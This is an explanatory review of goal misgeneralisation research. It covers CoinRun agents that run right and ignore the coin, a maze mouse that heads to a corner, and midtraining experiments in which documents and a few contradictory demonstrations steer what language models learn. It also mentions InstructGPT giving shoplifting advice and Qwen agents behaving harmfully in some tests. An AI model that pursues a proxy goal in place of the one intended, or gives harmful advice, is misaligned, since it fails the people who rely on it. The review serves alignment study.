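*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

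Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then put the coin in random places the character could reach. The agents still dodged the monsters but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agents were trained by reinforcement learning rather than IRL. They had no demonstrations, and the reward of 10 for the coin was exactly what the designers intended. As in IRL, however, the training data fit several goals. "Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level, so adding more of these levels could not distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues compare this to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, an ambiguity that a change of environment can remove. An IRL algorithm can at least report that several rewards fit, whereas reinforcement learning produces a single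 policy, and the goal it pursues depends on what was easiest to learn.

The two parts of the agent's network learned different goals. The critic, which estimates future reward, learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while the actor, which chooses actions, learned to go right. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall.

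An agent that fails in a new environment may also have no goal at all. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities of a trajectory τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d).

The first sum runs over reward functions R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over policies d that pursue nothing in particular. The prior η gives the probability of each before anyone sees the trajectory. This definition counts a case as goal misgeneralisation if the first sum is larger but the agent earns little of the true reward. Since p(τ|R) can be the maximum-entropy model, this amounts to applying IRL to the trained agent. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was over 99.9 per cent for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 7 per cent for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly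 becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Moving the coin in a few training levels

The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in only 2 per cent of levels, and these agents missed the coin much less often in the tests. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it by accident in half of these levels, "go right" earns 99 per cent as much as "get the coin", so a difference of about 1 per cent in reward was enough to change what the agents learned. Moving the coin in a larger share of levels helped more.

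*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere. A similar change helped less in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, but the mouse still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

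*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this maze. Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret across levels. If the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 100, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 per cent of its average reward. But under minimax regret, that one level can decide which policy is best, provided the training program can generate it.

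The partial goal "the coin counts, wherever it is" would separate the two goals in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues did not test a statement like this, and their agents might not have been able to use it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their analysis suggests that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Like Armstrong's rocket without a feature for hard acceleration, such an agent has no feature to which the statement could apply. Shah and colleagues likewise found that an agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. The agents in the original experiment, however, missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

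*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gets the extra information from a language model. It fits a second reward function to the model's preferences, then continues training the mouse on a weighted average of this reward and the original. This training uses the same mazes as before, with the cheese near the corner, so the second reward can help only if it distinguishes between the mouse's behaviors in those mazes.

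### Keeping both goals and asking which one is right

Armstrong later returned to the problem of unstated goals with a method that he and his co-authors call concept extrapolation. In Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), *CoinRun*, the agent forms two rival reward functions that agree in training, and then finds out which is correct. It does this in five steps:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and learns which situations give a reward.
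2. It explores 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, mostly moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 steps. It receives no reward there.
3. An algorithm called ACE compares these images with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions. One is high at the end of the level and the other at the coin.
4. A person looks at an image that scores well under each candidate and picks the one that shows success.
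5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version leaves out the person and maximises the average of the two candidates. The table compares both versions with a standard agent and with a simple program that always moves or jumps to the right.

| Agent | Information from the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
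| Always goes right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Images without rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | Images without rewards, and one human choice | 71.70% |

The images and the human choice each added about 6.3 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues describe the full agent's result as a more than fourfold improvement, because the full agent beats the program that always goes right by 16.2 points and the standard agent beats that program by only 3.6. The full agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, compared with 41 per cent for the standard agent. The tests used 50,000 levels, so the differences are not due to an unusual sample of levels. But it is unclear how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training, because there is only one figure for each agent.

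They write that the method uses no new reward information in the new environment. This is true of the prudent agent, but in the full version the person's choice is a partial goal, and this experiment is the most direct test of a partial goal in CoinRun. A single choice was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the possibilities to two. If neither had been about the coin, the person could not have picked the right one.

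The prudent agent doesn't need to ask, but its average gives the coin no priority over the wall. If monsters allow it to reach only one, it may go for the wall. The cautious robots in the lava example planned for the worst candidate instead of averaging.

ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how the algorithm finds its two candidates, so other researchers cannot easily check whether it would find the right ones in another environment. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practised on levels with the coin elsewhere, which may explain some of its advantage.

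### Rival goals outside CoinRun

Shah and colleagues extend the definition of goal misgeneralisation to systems that learn without rewards. One of their examples is simple IRL. An assistant watches a customer choose flights and infers weights c for each unit of cost, s for each stop, and n for flying at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. On two occasions she takes a non-stop night flight when all the other flights have a stop. With the prices in the example, her choices imply

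s ≤ 3c, s ≤ n − c and s ≤ n + c.

The weights 1, −5 and 2 also satisfy these inequalities. An assistant that learns them acts as if the customer liked expensive night flights, and next time it books the worst flight available.

If she told the assistant only that she prefers cheaper flights, the weights −1, −5 and 2 would still fit and would still favour night flights. But if she stated her weights for both cost and night flights, the inequalities would give s ≤ −4. The assistant would then know that a stop is at least as bad as four units of cost, and that she dislikes high prices and night flights. Shah and colleagues did not test this remedy.

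The table gives five other examples. The first two come from Langosco and colleagues and the rest from Shah and colleagues.

| Training | Behaviour outside training | Partial goal that would separate the rival goals | Whether the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a yellow line | Usually goes to a yellow gem instead of a red line | "The shape matters, not the colour" | No |
| Open chests when keys are scarce | Collects all the keys when keys are plentiful | "Keys have no value in themselves" | No |
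| Collect apples for 25 steps while monsters attack | Keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone | "Shields have no value in themselves" | No, but training for 100 steps solved the problem |
| Visit spheres in the right order, with an expert to follow | Follows a guide that goes in the wrong order | "The order matters, not the guide" | No, but the agent could see its penalties |
| Evaluate expressions with two unknowns | Asks a needless question when there are no unknowns | "Give the answer once all values are known" | Yes, and the problem remained |

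In training, the agent in the shields example sometimes earned a reward for collecting apples and never earned one for collecting a shield, so it had the information it needed to learn the right goal. But monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that overvalued shields still did well. Training data can therefore rule out a wrong goal in principle while giving the agent little reason to abandon it.

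The agent that followed the wrong guide did far worse than one that moved at random, even though it could see the penalties adding up. The guide had always been right in training, so the agent never needed to learn when to stop following it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did much less damage. One proposed remedy is to train the agent with a wider range of guides.

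In the last example, the learner was Gopher, a language model from 2021 with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained an instruction to give the value of an expression once all the variables were known, and ten examples with exactly two unknowns each. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. Under the instruction, it should have answered immediately, but it followed the pattern in the examples. Newer models may well not make this mistake.

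It isn't always clear whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where that was the right thing to do. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers too. Shah and colleagues therefore call it only a possible example of a goal that fit the training environment and failed outside it.

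More varied training solved the problem in several of these cases, but only after the researchers knew which variation was missing. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay the same throughout any training, and that it is hard to predict which will change afterward.

### The same demonstrations after different documents

A language model can learn from documents as well as demonstrations, so researchers can test whether a written description changes what a model learns from the same demonstrations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tests this with models that assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter that prioritises qualified crews that have had less work. Another describes dispatchers who maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

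The researchers trained a model on one set of documents, a stage called midtraining, and then gave it general practice in following instructions. Finally, they showed it 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. These demonstrations were like the CoinRun levels with the coin at the end. The researchers then tested the model on voyages where the two goals favoured different crews.

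GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90 per cent of tests after being given documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew in 92 per cent after being given documents about profit. The demonstrations were identical, so only the documents could have caused this difference, which means that a written partial goal determined how the model generalised in this simple setting.

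The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model now followed the charter in only 13 per cent of tests, and the second chose the cheapest crew in only 46 per cent. The 164 demonstrations contained fewer than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the model had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents.

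Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect of midtraining is brittle. But the contradictory 2 per cent of demonstrations matter more than their share suggests, because the other 98 per cent contained no information about which goal was right. Suppose a dispatcher who follows the charter picks the cheapest crew by mistake on 5 per cent of such voyages, and one who maximises profit picks it on 95 per cent. Each contradictory demonstration is then 19 times as likely to come from the second dispatcher. A learner that saw 164 of them, and none that favoured the charter, would have good reason to doubt the documents. The same sensitivity to a few unusual examples helped in CoinRun, where the unusual levels showed the right goal, but it does harm if the unusual demonstrations are mistakes.

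In another test, 10 per cent of the demonstrations favoured the charter, 10 per cent favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Despite this balance, the influence of the documents weakened, whichever set the model had read.

After the contradictory demonstrations, the model that had read about the charter was more sensitive to price and less likely to follow the charter when doing so cost more. Asking the model about its goal would not have revealed this change, because it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

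### Affordable cream cheese

Baines and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier work on "model spec midtraining", which combines documents about a model's intended values with demonstrations. In one experiment, the demonstrations show a preference for cream cheese, and the documents associate it with either affordability or America. If the documents affect how the model generalizes, the same demonstrations should lead to a broader preference for affordable things in one case and American things in the other.

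To measure this, let T be the strength of the broader preference. The researchers calculate

(T with both − T with demonstrations only) − (T with documents only − T with neither).

The second bracket is the effect of the documents alone, so a positive result means the documents have a larger effect when the model also sees the demonstrations. Across six models and two preferences, affordability and America, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were not significant. The model with the largest effect for each preference showed none for the other. Not all of the original data and scoring code was available, so this was only an approximate reproduction.

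The documents helped more in tests of harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. Given demonstrations of good behaviour, one version of the Qwen model behaved harmfully in 6 per cent of tests with the documents and 44 per cent without them. When 2 per cent of the demonstrations showed the opposite behaviour, these rates rose to 31 and 65 per cent.

### Rules that appear only in the documents

A written specification would be especially useful if it could teach rules that nobody demonstrates. To test this, the researchers left two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew out of the demonstrations. One of the omitted rules excludes crews that have already completed three voyages that week. In this experiment, all the demonstrations followed the charter even when another crew was cheaper.

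The models learned the five demonstrated rules perfectly with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's success from 19 to 53 per cent and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26 to 37 per cent. Some of the documents contained worked examples of these two rules, and both models gained less when general descriptions replaced those documents.

Baines and colleagues found a similar problem with "Python 4", an invented programming language. Their largest model had read about eight of the language's rules, and they then demonstrated four of them. The model's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 per cent, but its use of the other four fell from 75 to 50 per cent. It may have treated the absence of those four from the demonstrations as evidence against them, much as the constraint algorithm forbade a road that the student had merely not used. They call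 the result surprising and do not establish its cause.

The effect of the documents also depends on the training method. With another Gemma model, they increased charter-following by 34 per cent when the model learned from demonstrations, but by only 8 per cent when it learned by reinforcement on the same ambiguous voyages without reasoning first. With reinforcement, models with and without the documents both came to prefer the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned before answering often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, and sometimes quoted it, but then still chose the cheapest one.

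OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes similar early results. The effects of midtraining on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored much the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. But Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which training on documents about a model's principles improved its behaviour in new situations, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

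The researchers' own experiments mostly used one training run per condition, and the main setting is much simpler than the situations in which a model's values would matter. The researchers also expect that AI companies have more effective methods than the public ones used in these experiments.
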